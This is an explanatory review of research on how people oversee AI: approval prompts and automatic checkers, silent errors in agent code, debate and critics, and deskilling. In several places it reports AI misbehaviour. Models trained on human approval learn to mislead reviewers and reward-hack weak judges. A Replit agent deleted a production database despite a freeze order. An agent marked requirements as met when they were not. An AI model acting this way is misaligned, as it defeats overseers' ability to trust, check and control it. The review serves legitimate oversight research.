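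Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that when the message mentioned friends or relatives who played down the symptoms, the chatbot's advice in borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care. This weakens the user as a check on the chatbot. A user who wrongly believes that her chest pain is nothing serious may describe it that way, and the chatbot may then confirm her mistake in what looks like independent advice.

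Doctors deal with incomplete accounts by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and interview matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. It argues that tests of medical chatbots begin too late, after someone has already turned a patient's vague complaint into a well-formed question. On this view, much of the failure that Bean and colleagues measured happened because the chatbot didn't interview its user, not because the user judged badly.

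### Approving an agent's commands

Users of agents often face a simpler decision, which is whether to allow a single action. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a large planted-error test of such decisions in August 2026. Its coding agent, Claude Code, normally sends an approval prompt before it runs a command on the user's computer. In "auto mode", an automatic checker reviews each action instead and blocks the risky ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the checker with people.

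A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the checker blocked 937 of them (89%).

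Testers also got worse as they went on. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed flat. This is the familiar decline in vigilance, but testers missed most of the dangerous commands even at the start.

Anthropic also reported how the two sets of decisions overlapped, and from that one can work out the full comparison.

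| | Checker blocked it | Checker allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught six commands that the checker missed. If every action had needed approval from both, they would have stopped 943 commands, raising the catch rate from the checker's 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the checker blocked but only 5% of the 116 it let through. If their mistakes had been independent of the checker's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116. The commands that the checker missed apparently also looked harmless to people, and a second overseer adds little if she misses the same things as the first. In practice she might add even less, because dangerous commands are easier to miss when a checker has already removed most of them.

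There are good reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Anthropic sells Claude Code and has a commercial interest in agents that run for hours without interruption. The testers were working on code that was not their own, in an environment built for the study, so they had nothing to lose by pressing "approve". A developer who might wipe out a year of her own work would probably read more carefully. But the testers were professionals, and the florist would recognise fewer dangerous commands. Anthropic also gave no false alarm rate for either side, so the comparison is incomplete.

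Weaker evidence from actual use supports the same conclusion. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged and used a model to grade how harmful the agent's actions were. Of these sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who approved actions manually may have been doing riskier work. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

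Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them. The evidence that approval had become a reflex comes from the planted errors. By June 2026, 62% of users had also turned off at least some prompts at some point, by bypassing permissions or clicking "don't ask again" for the tool that runs commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed.

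The same users reject 39% of the plans an agent shows them, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. Some rejections will reflect a change of mind or a matter of taste, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch mistakes, but users evidently read plans. They see a plan once, before the work begins, and it describes the agent's intended actions in terms they can compare with what they want. Permission prompts come dozens of times a day, and each concerns a technical detail whose consequences the user may not be able to work out. The florist, for example, would find "cancel the contract and accept any fee" easier to judge than a script that searches her mailbox.

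People who use the agent a lot seem to solve this problem themselves. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises an earlier study from February 2026, in which Anthropic analysed millions of interactions. Experienced users approved actions automatically more often than newcomers did, but they also interrupted the agent more often, especially when something looked unusual. They had moved from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed. That may be a sensible use of limited attention, but an interruption counts as oversight only if it comes at the right moment, and the data do not include how many errors experienced users let pass.

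In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps for individual subscribers and teams, so many ordinary users will see far fewer approval prompts. Any supervision they provide will come before the work starts or after it ends.

### Errors in finished work

A user who checks an agent's work at the end has more time and evidence than someone who answers a prompt, but also has more to read and can easily mistake a working result for a correct one. Some mistakes are silent errors, which show no visible sign of failure and can be found only by deliberate checking. To study how people deal with them, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026, *Looks Fine to Me*) asked 36 people with at least basic Python programming skills to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed an automatic check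 in two, with a comment that pointed to the problem, and passed the check despite a silent error in the other two. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions and that passing it did not guarantee the code was right.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors with a usable result, or 39%. Laziness explains little of the failure to fix the rest, since in 65 of the 71 cases participants did something beyond the compulsory check, such as running an example or asking the agent to look over its own code. But they examined a risk specific to the task in only 40 cases, and in 35 of those their checking produced evidence that exposed the error. In five of these 35 cases, the participant had the evidence on screen but did not see what it meant. Participants recognised the other 30 errors and fixed 26 of them. They fixed two more errors by other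 routes.

In one task, the agent had to add up a gym member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal the mistake, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Nine of 12 participants fixed this mistake. In another task, the agent wrongly merged back-to-back classes in the same room, and only one of 12 participants fixed that. Most people know what a refund should do to a bill, but fewer will think to check what happens when one class ends at the exact minute the next begins.

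Beginners fixed 17% of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The groups were small, with only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the increase with skill is unlikely to be due to chance. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. People who often delegated long tasks to agents were no better at finding the errors than people who seldom did. Familiarity with the tool is therefore a poor substitute for knowledge of the task, and users may not become good supervisors simply through practice with AI.

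Visible failures made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came directly after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive, though it fits the older finding that people relax quickly when a machine works well.

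Feedback on their own performance may have helped more. After the first three tasks, participants learned which of their solutions had been correct. They then fixed 51% of the silent errors in the second half, up from 28% in the first half. They did not check more often than before, but their checks were better targeted and they understood the results better. Practice with the tasks could explain part of the improvement. But feedback also mattered in Jones and colleagues' study of chatbots, where people adjusted their trust only if they learned the right answers.

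Web agents pose similar problems for people who are not programming. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies at a large technology company, each with 12 employees using an experimental agent that browses the web and shows a record of every step. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Half of the people affected noticed the estimate, and none of them arrived at the correct figure. Another participant, ordering a pizza, believed the agent's record that it had put three items in the basket, although the basket on the screen held only two.

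These participants had a full record of the agent's actions, but they found it long and tiresome to read. In the second study, people judged finished answers using three kinds of shorter summary, and they still missed many wrong ones. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. This comparison is rough because the tasks differed between the summary designs. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart shows the overall plan more clearly than a mistake in a single step, and one such mistake can make the answer wrong even when the plan is sensible.

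Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built an interface around requirements and assumptions, linked to the relevant evidence, and tested it on 12 new participants. When participants correctly spotted a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 with the standard display. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77% compared with 73%. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the small gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that they wrongly rejected with the standard display.

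### Why confidence is a poor guide

In these experiments, users' confidence barely fell when something was wrong, so those who cannot check everything can't rely on feeling unsure to decide when to check most. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants rated how sure they were that their finished code met every requirement. They gave a rating of four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 cases where they had failed to fix a silent error. Their average confidence was only slightly lower for the errors they missed than for those they fixed. It also did not fall much after they had seen their first results, even though their work had improved by then.

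Participants also felt a little more confident about the class timetable, where they fixed 8% of the errors, than about a task on merging labels, where they fixed 50%. They apparently based their confidence on how the code looked, which doesn't reveal silent errors.

Interfaces and chatbots can also raise confidence without improving judgement. People who accepted a wrong answer rated their confidence at 4.8 out of seven with Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' new display, compared with 3.6 with the old one. The green ticks beside each requirement may have reassured them, even where the agent had ticked a requirement it had not met. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that in Shaw and Nave's experiments, access to a chatbot made people more confident in their answers even when its advice was completely wrong. With faulty advice,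 they answered correctly about 31% of the time.

People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better indication of whether they had caught the error than how sure they felt. Sixteen participants in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed one silent error and missed the other. On average, they rated their checking almost a point higher, on a five-point scale, for the task where they fixed the error. The ratings were useful only for comparing the same person's checking across tasks, because some people call every check thorough. Participants also spent longer on tasks where they fixed the error (10.8 minutes) than on tasks where they missed it (5.8 minutes), though part of the extra time must have gone into the repair. Users would therefore do better to ask themselves what they have tested than how sure they feel.

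### Mistakes that come without a chance to intervene

All of these experiments gave people a chance to catch the error, which they may not get outside the laboratory. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 695 incidents from two public collections of AI failures and sorted them into 12 types. Every type occurred both when a person took part in each step and when the agent worked largely alone, so keeping a person involved did not rule out any of them. When agents had more autonomy, the harm was more likely to affect people who had never used the agent, or to be impossible to undo.

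Such collections cannot show what share of errors people catch, because an error that someone stops in time rarely becomes a public incident. They do show how much users' control over an agent depends on the way they or a company set it up. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love for a journalist in 2023, the journalist could close the window. When a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a business's production database in July 2025, the founder learned of it only afterwards. The founder had already given a clear order to freeze all changes, but the agent still had the power to delete the data.

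## Can someone supervise AI in a field he or she does not know?

Being able to stop an agent is of little use to someone who cannot tell whether its work is right. Whether a user can tell depends partly on what she knows and partly on how the result can be checked.

A florist can check some of an AI agent's results herself. She can ring the restaurant to confirm a table it booked, redo a sum on a calculator, or place a test order in her new online shop. Other results need a tool that she has reason to trust. A proof checker, for example, is a program that accepts a formal mathematical proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. No such tool exists for a diagnosis or a legal strategy, so judging either takes expertise. A doctor has to know which other illnesses cause the same symptoms, and a lawyer has to estimate how a court will react.

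One piece of work may need several of these checks. The florist can see that her shop takes orders, and a scanner can look for known security holes, but she needs a lawyer to judge whether the shop handles customers' data lawfully.

### When checking is easier than doing

Checking an answer is easier than finding it when a short test can confirm the answer. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes a while, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 89 × 97 = 8,633. Similarly, if an agent reports that a clause on page six of a contract waives the florist's fee, the user can turn to page six and read the clause.

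She loses this advantage when the agent reports that something does not exist. To confirm that no clause waives the fee, she would have to read the whole contract and recognise any wording that could count as a waiver. "This is the cheapest flight" and "this program has no security holes" also depend on something not existing, and checking such claims can take as much work as the original task.

A task can be easy to check even if nobody can define what makes an answer right. The UK AI Security Institute paper *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls tasks "crisp" if they have clear criteria for success and "fuzzy" if they do not. Deciding whether a photograph contains a bus is fuzzy, yet almost anyone can do it. Bowkis and colleagues worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists,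 for example, widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. Experiments eventually corrected them, but a user who follows a bad legal strategy may learn that it was bad only when she loses the case.

A proof checker does not remove the need for human judgement either, because someone still has to confirm that the right statement was proved. Suppose a program sorts the florist's invoices by date and comes with a proof that its output is always in date order. A program that deletes every invoice could come with a valid proof of the same statement, since an empty list is in order too. The statement should also have required the output to contain every invoice from the input. The florist might notice this gap if someone put the statement into plain words, but she would have little chance with a statement about encryption. A formal proof leaves people much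 less to check, but what remains may still need an expert.

### How an overseer can make results worse

An overseer who is less accurate than the AI can do harm by replacing its right answers with wrong ones. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed differences in standard deviations (Hedges' g) to compare experiments with different scoring systems. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23).

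When people outperformed the AI, combining the two worked better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

One research team tried the same set-up on several tasks. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are better at knowing when to trust their own judgement over the machine's.

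A short calculation shows how good an overseer has to be. Suppose a task has two possible answers, so that rejecting one means choosing the other. If the AI is right with probability a, an overseer with catch rate c and false alarm rate f changes the overall accuracy by

(1 − a)c − af

This is positive only if c/f is greater than a/(1 − a). With the hotel reviews, the overseer's catch rate had to be at least 2.7 times her false alarm rate. She would produce the observed drop to 69% if, in every 100 reviews, she corrected 9 of the AI's 27 errors and wrongly changed 13 of its 73 correct verdicts. The catch rate has to be nine times the false alarm rate if the AI is right 90% of the time, and 99 times if it is right 99% of the time.

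The calculation weights both kinds of mistake equally and assumes that the overseer replaces the machine's answer with her own. If she can instead pause the work and ask a specialist, a false alarm causes only delay and expense. A layperson in an unfamiliar field therefore does better to question an answer than to overrule it.

Newer AI has not removed the problem. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same three researchers, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them absent from the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. The researchers also checked only small samples of the agents' work. But the figure agrees with the earlier result, which they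 had compiled by hand.

### Experts miss planted errors too

A fair test compares laypeople with real experts, who also make mistakes. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested how 12 experts, defined as people with a degree and teaching experience, responded to planted errors. The experts first scored 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. Then they saw an AI judge's scores and reasons, and rated how far they agreed with each score. The researchers had secretly changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale, and 26 of these errors were usable.

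The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly rejected 10% of the correct scores. They caught 55% of four-point errors but only 29% of two-point errors. The conditions favoured them, because they had already formed their own opinion of each video, they had instructions to verify the AI's scores rather than copy them, and the researchers had excluded errors that could be spotted only with knowledge from outside the video. On a yes-or-no task, an overseer with these rates who overrode every answer she doubted would improve the results only if the machine was right less than about 81% of the time.

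One video about cell division put the copying of DNA at the wrong stage. The AI judge noticed the mistake, but all 12 teaching experts had accepted the explanation, and one commented that they didn't know enough biology to judge it. Outside their own subject, they were in much the same position as the florist. A general qualification is a weak substitute for skill in the particular task, which also mattered for the programmers who looked for silent errors.

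### How critiques and debates are meant to help

Few people are experts in everything they use AI for, so researchers have tried giving users a second AI as a critic. The critic reads the first AI's output and lists the faults it finds, with reasons. The user then checks the faults she can and decides whether to accept the output. If the florist's agent reports that she owes the fee, a critic might point her to the waiver on page six. She could then compare that one clause with her new address instead of searching the whole contract. But a critic can also invent a fault or miss a real one, so a critique that lists no faults doesn't prove that the output is right.

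Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI that knows more than its overseers. The researcher assigns opposite answers to two copies of a model. Each copy writes an opening argument, reads the other's and replies, often for three rounds. A judge who knows less than the debaters reads the exchange, sometimes asks questions, and picks the answer that seems right. When developers use debate for training, they reward the winner. Proponents hope that exposing a lie is easier than defending one, which would give the honest side an advantage.

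Researchers usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for the wrong answer half the time. Early results were mixed, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In 2022, short debates did not help judges answer questions about a long text. In 2023 and 2024, debate helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. Without that advantage, judges did not consistently do better with debate than when they answered directly.

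Two newer studies tested ordinary people on factual questions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed claims about the disease before and after questioning either two AI debaters or a single adviser. There were 448 sessions of each type.

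Carro and colleagues recruited 507 non-experts as judges for five experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as "mirror life". Each judge read one exchange, in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued in turns of up to 100 words. By design, about half the judges began with a false belief about the topic, so their accuracy before the debate was low.

| Study | Help the judges received | Correct before | Correct after |
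|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate helped in both studies, but a single adviser did not. In 140 of Rahman and colleagues' single-adviser sessions, the judge began with the correct answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one. The judge gave up the correct answer in about half of these sessions. Someone who consults a single chatbot is in a similar position, although most chatbots are right more often than these advisers were.

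The gains were still modest. In the study by Carro and colleagues, judges who had read a debate were right 57.6% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Discussing the debate afterwards did not improve their accuracy. Confidence was a better guide to accuracy than in the experiments on finished code, since judges who were at least 75% sure after a debate or a group session were right 74% of the time. Even so, a user who relied on debate for medical or legal decisions would be wrong far too often.

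### Which kinds of help work

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people recruited online whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. Working alone, an AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least sure, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of the people was right 71.3% of the time. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

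Jain and colleagues then tried nine ways of presenting the AI's research to people who were judging these difficult sentences. Only showing them the search results and quotations without a verdict improved accuracy significantly. This helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they too often accepted its wrong verdicts. Showing them two opposing arguments, as in a short debate, did not help.

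Showing people the evidence alone worked, perhaps because they had to reach their own conclusions. Their majority votes, combined with the AI's confident verdicts, brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. But after more practice, people without help had improved so much that the evidence no longer made a difference, and showing people the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence made them do worse.

This success has been hard to repeat elsewhere. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 420 laypeople with GPT-5-mini on questions about knowledge, long texts and deception. The model's accuracy was about 19 percentage points higher. The people were right and the model wrong in only 8.9% of cases, and the model's confidence was a poor guide to which cases these were. Combining the two sets of answers raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%.

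Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, used tasks closer to oversight, such as spotting deception or unsafe plans. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people and took the most common answer of three people on each item. These answers were right 62.5% of the time and the AI's 65.3%, but the people and the AI were often wrong on different items. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right 78% of the time.

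Two findings favour lay oversight. People's mistakes overlapped less with an AI's than two AI models' mistakes did with each other, so a human check can catch some mistakes that a second model would miss. The lay raters, working without help, also recognised 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans in one set of tasks.

But this advantage shrank when people had help from the AI. On questions that the AI got wrong, people were right 36.7% of the time on their own and 20.6% when they saw three possible answers from the AI with reasons. With a second method, in which the AI split the question into parts and suggested answers to them, accuracy fell similarly, from 36.2% to 21.8%. Shi and colleagues did not design these comparisons to establish cause and effect. With both methods, people were more accurate where the AI was right but less accurate where it was wrong, which is where an overseer is needed.

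OpenAI's CriticGPT, a 2024 model that finds bugs in code, did better than individual people, but Jain and colleagues note that people working with it did no better than the model alone. Stronger AI may be harder to oversee. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate was the most successful, but all four succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

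### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

Training can select for errors that people miss. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developer adjusts the first model to get high predicted ratings. This rewards answers that people approve of, even when they are wrong. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the errors left after such training will be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

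Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with 35 experienced readers and 10 student programmers. The readers had three minutes to judge an answer about a long text, and the programmers had ten minutes to judge a program. After RLHF, the models were barely more accurate, but people approved their answers more often. The share of wrong answers people accepted rose from 41% to 65% in one version of the reading task, from 47% to 70% in another, and from 30% to 48% in programming. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the programmers wrote.

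These figures may be much too high. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that it cut the reading passages short. In about 86% to 88% of cases, the model received too little of the text to work out the answer, and the system that scored it received none of it. Since the model could hardly learn to answer correctly, its best option was to learn to sound convincing.

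When Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the reading experiments with the full text and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the misleading behaviour did not appear. They did not repeat the tests with people. They accept that training on human approval can reward misleading answers, but question how large the effect is in normal training. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers some separate support for the general risk. After RLHF, a model received more top ratings from evaluators but also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording and unverified claims.

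Debate might reduce this problem during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems with a weaker AI as the judge. When the model only had to convince the judge, its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. When a critic argued against each solution, accuracy peaked about two percentage points higher and stayed near the peak for much longer.

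In early trials, the critic learned to write at length and won nearly every time because the judge favoured long arguments. The researchers therefore limited its critiques to 150 words. The study used no human judges, and lay judges may have their own weaknesses that a critic could learn to exploit.

### What the layperson still contributes

Even if other AI systems do most of the checking, the user still has information they lack. The florist knows that her brother needs the internet connection until June, which no contract or legal database records. She decides whether saving €180 is worth a week of phone calls and whether to press a weak legal claim. She also has to consent before anyone ends her contract, however good the advice. Jain and colleagues argue similarly about values that people are by definition more accurate than an AI about what people want, and that somebody has to ask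 them in new situations.

Asking people for their judgement does not always produce a reliable answer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often make up a preference on the spot, influenced by how the question is put. When the researchers removed the least consistent raters from a set of judgements about harmful content, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked people to compare pieces of text and secretly swapped some of their choices. The participants missed 91% of the swaps.

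These findings are a reason not to treat every click as a considered judgement. They are weaker evidence about preferences that matter to a person's own life, because the people in Wu's experiment compared unfamiliar texts in which they had no stake. The florist is unlikely to overlook a swap that leaves her brother without internet. But she may not think to mention him unless the agent asks, just as many users of medical chatbots left out important symptoms.

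There is some evidence for dividing the work along these lines. Only three experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis gave people and AI separate parts of a task from the start. On average, people and AI together did better than either alone (g = 0.22), but with so few experiments this could be chance. The 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations with some division of labour did better than those without, though other differences between the experiments might explain this. For the florist's contract, one AI could read the terms and another could look for clauses the first had missed. The agent would then show her the clause that decides the fee, and ask whether anyone still needs the connection and whether she wants to go ahead.

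## Do people keep their skills and independence when they rely on AI?

If AI tools read the florist's contracts for her, she will get no practice at reading them herself. Whether she is better off depends on which abilities she gives up and whether she will need them later. Researchers have begun to measure such losses, but most of their experiments last between an hour and a few weeks, while skills and habits take years to form.

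### The two parts of domain autonomy

*Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) divides domain autonomy into two components. Skilled competence is the ability to make informed judgements within a field. Authentic value-formation is the capacity to form values and preferences in that field that are genuinely one's own. A newspaper columnist could lose one and keep the other. She might still have firm opinions but be unable to write a column without a chatbot, or she might write fluently but repeat opinions she picked up from a chatbot without noticing.

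A decision aid can weaken its users' competence immediately, because most AI gives no sign that it is failing, and users often can't tell when to stop relying on it and question it. By contrast, a broken shovel looks broken, and a radiologist can see that a patient is breathing during an MRI scan and pause it. Over time, AI users may also lose knowledge and confidence in their own judgement. Buijsman and colleagues think these losses together make users overrule the AI less often, because they are worse at spotting errors and less sure of themselves.

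An aid weakens value-formation when it changes what the user cares about without her noticing. Philosophers disagree about what makes a change of values authentic, but Buijsman and colleagues propose that, at minimum, the person must be able in principle to become aware of the change. Otherwise she cannot ask whether it fits her deeper commitments. They consider this loss harder to repair than lost competence, which may sometimes return once she stops using the AI.

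Their condition needs to be applied carefully, because people absorb values from parents, colleagues and newspapers without noticing, and few would call all of those values inauthentic. But readers can usually find out which way a newspaper leans. A chatbot's leanings are harder to identify, and one chatbot may push millions of people in the same direction.

Relying on AI may lead to different kinds of loss, and evidence about one kind is weak evidence about another. An experienced doctor may lose a skill, and a student may never learn it. Someone whose skills are intact may still act on beliefs or values that are not her own.

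### Skills that people already have

The best-known evidence on whether people keep their existing skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths called polyps in the bowel. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, and patients whose doctors have a high adenoma detection rate are less likely to get bowel cancer. AI software marks suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

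Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced such software. They compared only colonoscopies that doctors performed without it, in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the study covered 1,443 procedures by 19 experienced doctors. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of procedures before the introduction and in 22.4% afterwards.

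This is a correlation. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but other differences between the patients or the seasons could explain it. The researchers concluded only that continuous exposure to AI "might" reduce detection, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *AI exposure may reduce polyp detection skills*.

One of them, Yuichi Mori, also worked on a Norwegian trial that found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

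| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change from the first phase to the last in either group. Six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same. But the trial was not randomised, and every doctor went through the phases in the same order, so growing experience could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. That range doesn't rule out a modest decline, but it fits poorly with one as large as in Poland, where the odds of finding an adenoma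 fell by 31%.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients during the months when they examined others without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The loss may therefore be temporary. An earlier eye-tracking study found that doctors' eyes move around the screen less when the AI is on, so the Polish doctors may have got used to searching less actively but still recognize an adenoma when they look at one.

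A study by Okumura and colleagues complicates this explanation. Its doctors also performed some colonoscopies without AI after its introduction, but their unassisted detection rates did not fall over three years. They too, however, may have been improving with experience. The evidence that AI erodes established skill is therefore mixed. If the loss does occur and fades only after people stop using AI, the Norwegian result offers lay users little reassurance, because someone who writes some letters with a chatbot and others without it is in much the same position as the Polish doctors.

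### Skills that people never acquire

The evidence on learners is stronger because researchers can decide at random who gets AI. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. The trial ran in autumn 2023 over four 90-minute mathematics sessions in about fifty classrooms, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some students practised with ChatGPT, some with a version that gave hints and withheld the answers, and some without AI.

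KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with the ordinary ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17% worse on the test. The ordinary version caused the lower scores, though the evidence comes from one school, one subject and a 2023 chatbot. A version that gave hints prevented this harm, but its users did only about as well on the test as students without AI, despite solving 127% more practice problems. A teacher who judged either group by its practice work would have greatly overestimated how much it had learned.

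Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised trial at Anthropic with 52 adults who could already program, more than half of whom had at least seven years' experience. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half had a chat assistant that could write the full solution, and the rest were supposed to work without AI. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. In two early pilots, between 25% and 35% of the people in the no-AI group used it anyway, so the researchers moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

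In the main trial, the group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz, which Shen and Tamkin report as a 17% gap. The AI group was not significantly faster either. The gap was widest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, the skill a supervisor of AI-written code needs most. Participants without AI probably practised this skill more, because they ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the AI group, and had to fix them on their own.

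Participants used the assistant in very different ways:

| Use of the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got code from it, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
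| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it check or repair their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 17% gap is causal, but the differences in this table are only correlations because participants chose how to use the assistant. People who ask about concepts may simply be more curious or better programmers. The groups were also tiny, and the trial covered only an hour's work on one library, which nobody needed for a job. Shen and Tamkin expect a greater loss with agents, which leave the user even less to do. That is plausible, but they tested only a chat assistant.

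AI may also make people less willing to keep trying. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes a reading experiment with 168 people, some of whom had AI help until the last three questions. That group answered 76% of those three questions correctly, compared with 89% for people who had never had help, and skipped more of them. Experiments with mathematics problems produced the same pattern. Some participants may just have been annoyed at losing a tool partway through, but a drop in persistence would still matter for oversight, because people are tempted to skip the effort of checking a machine's work.

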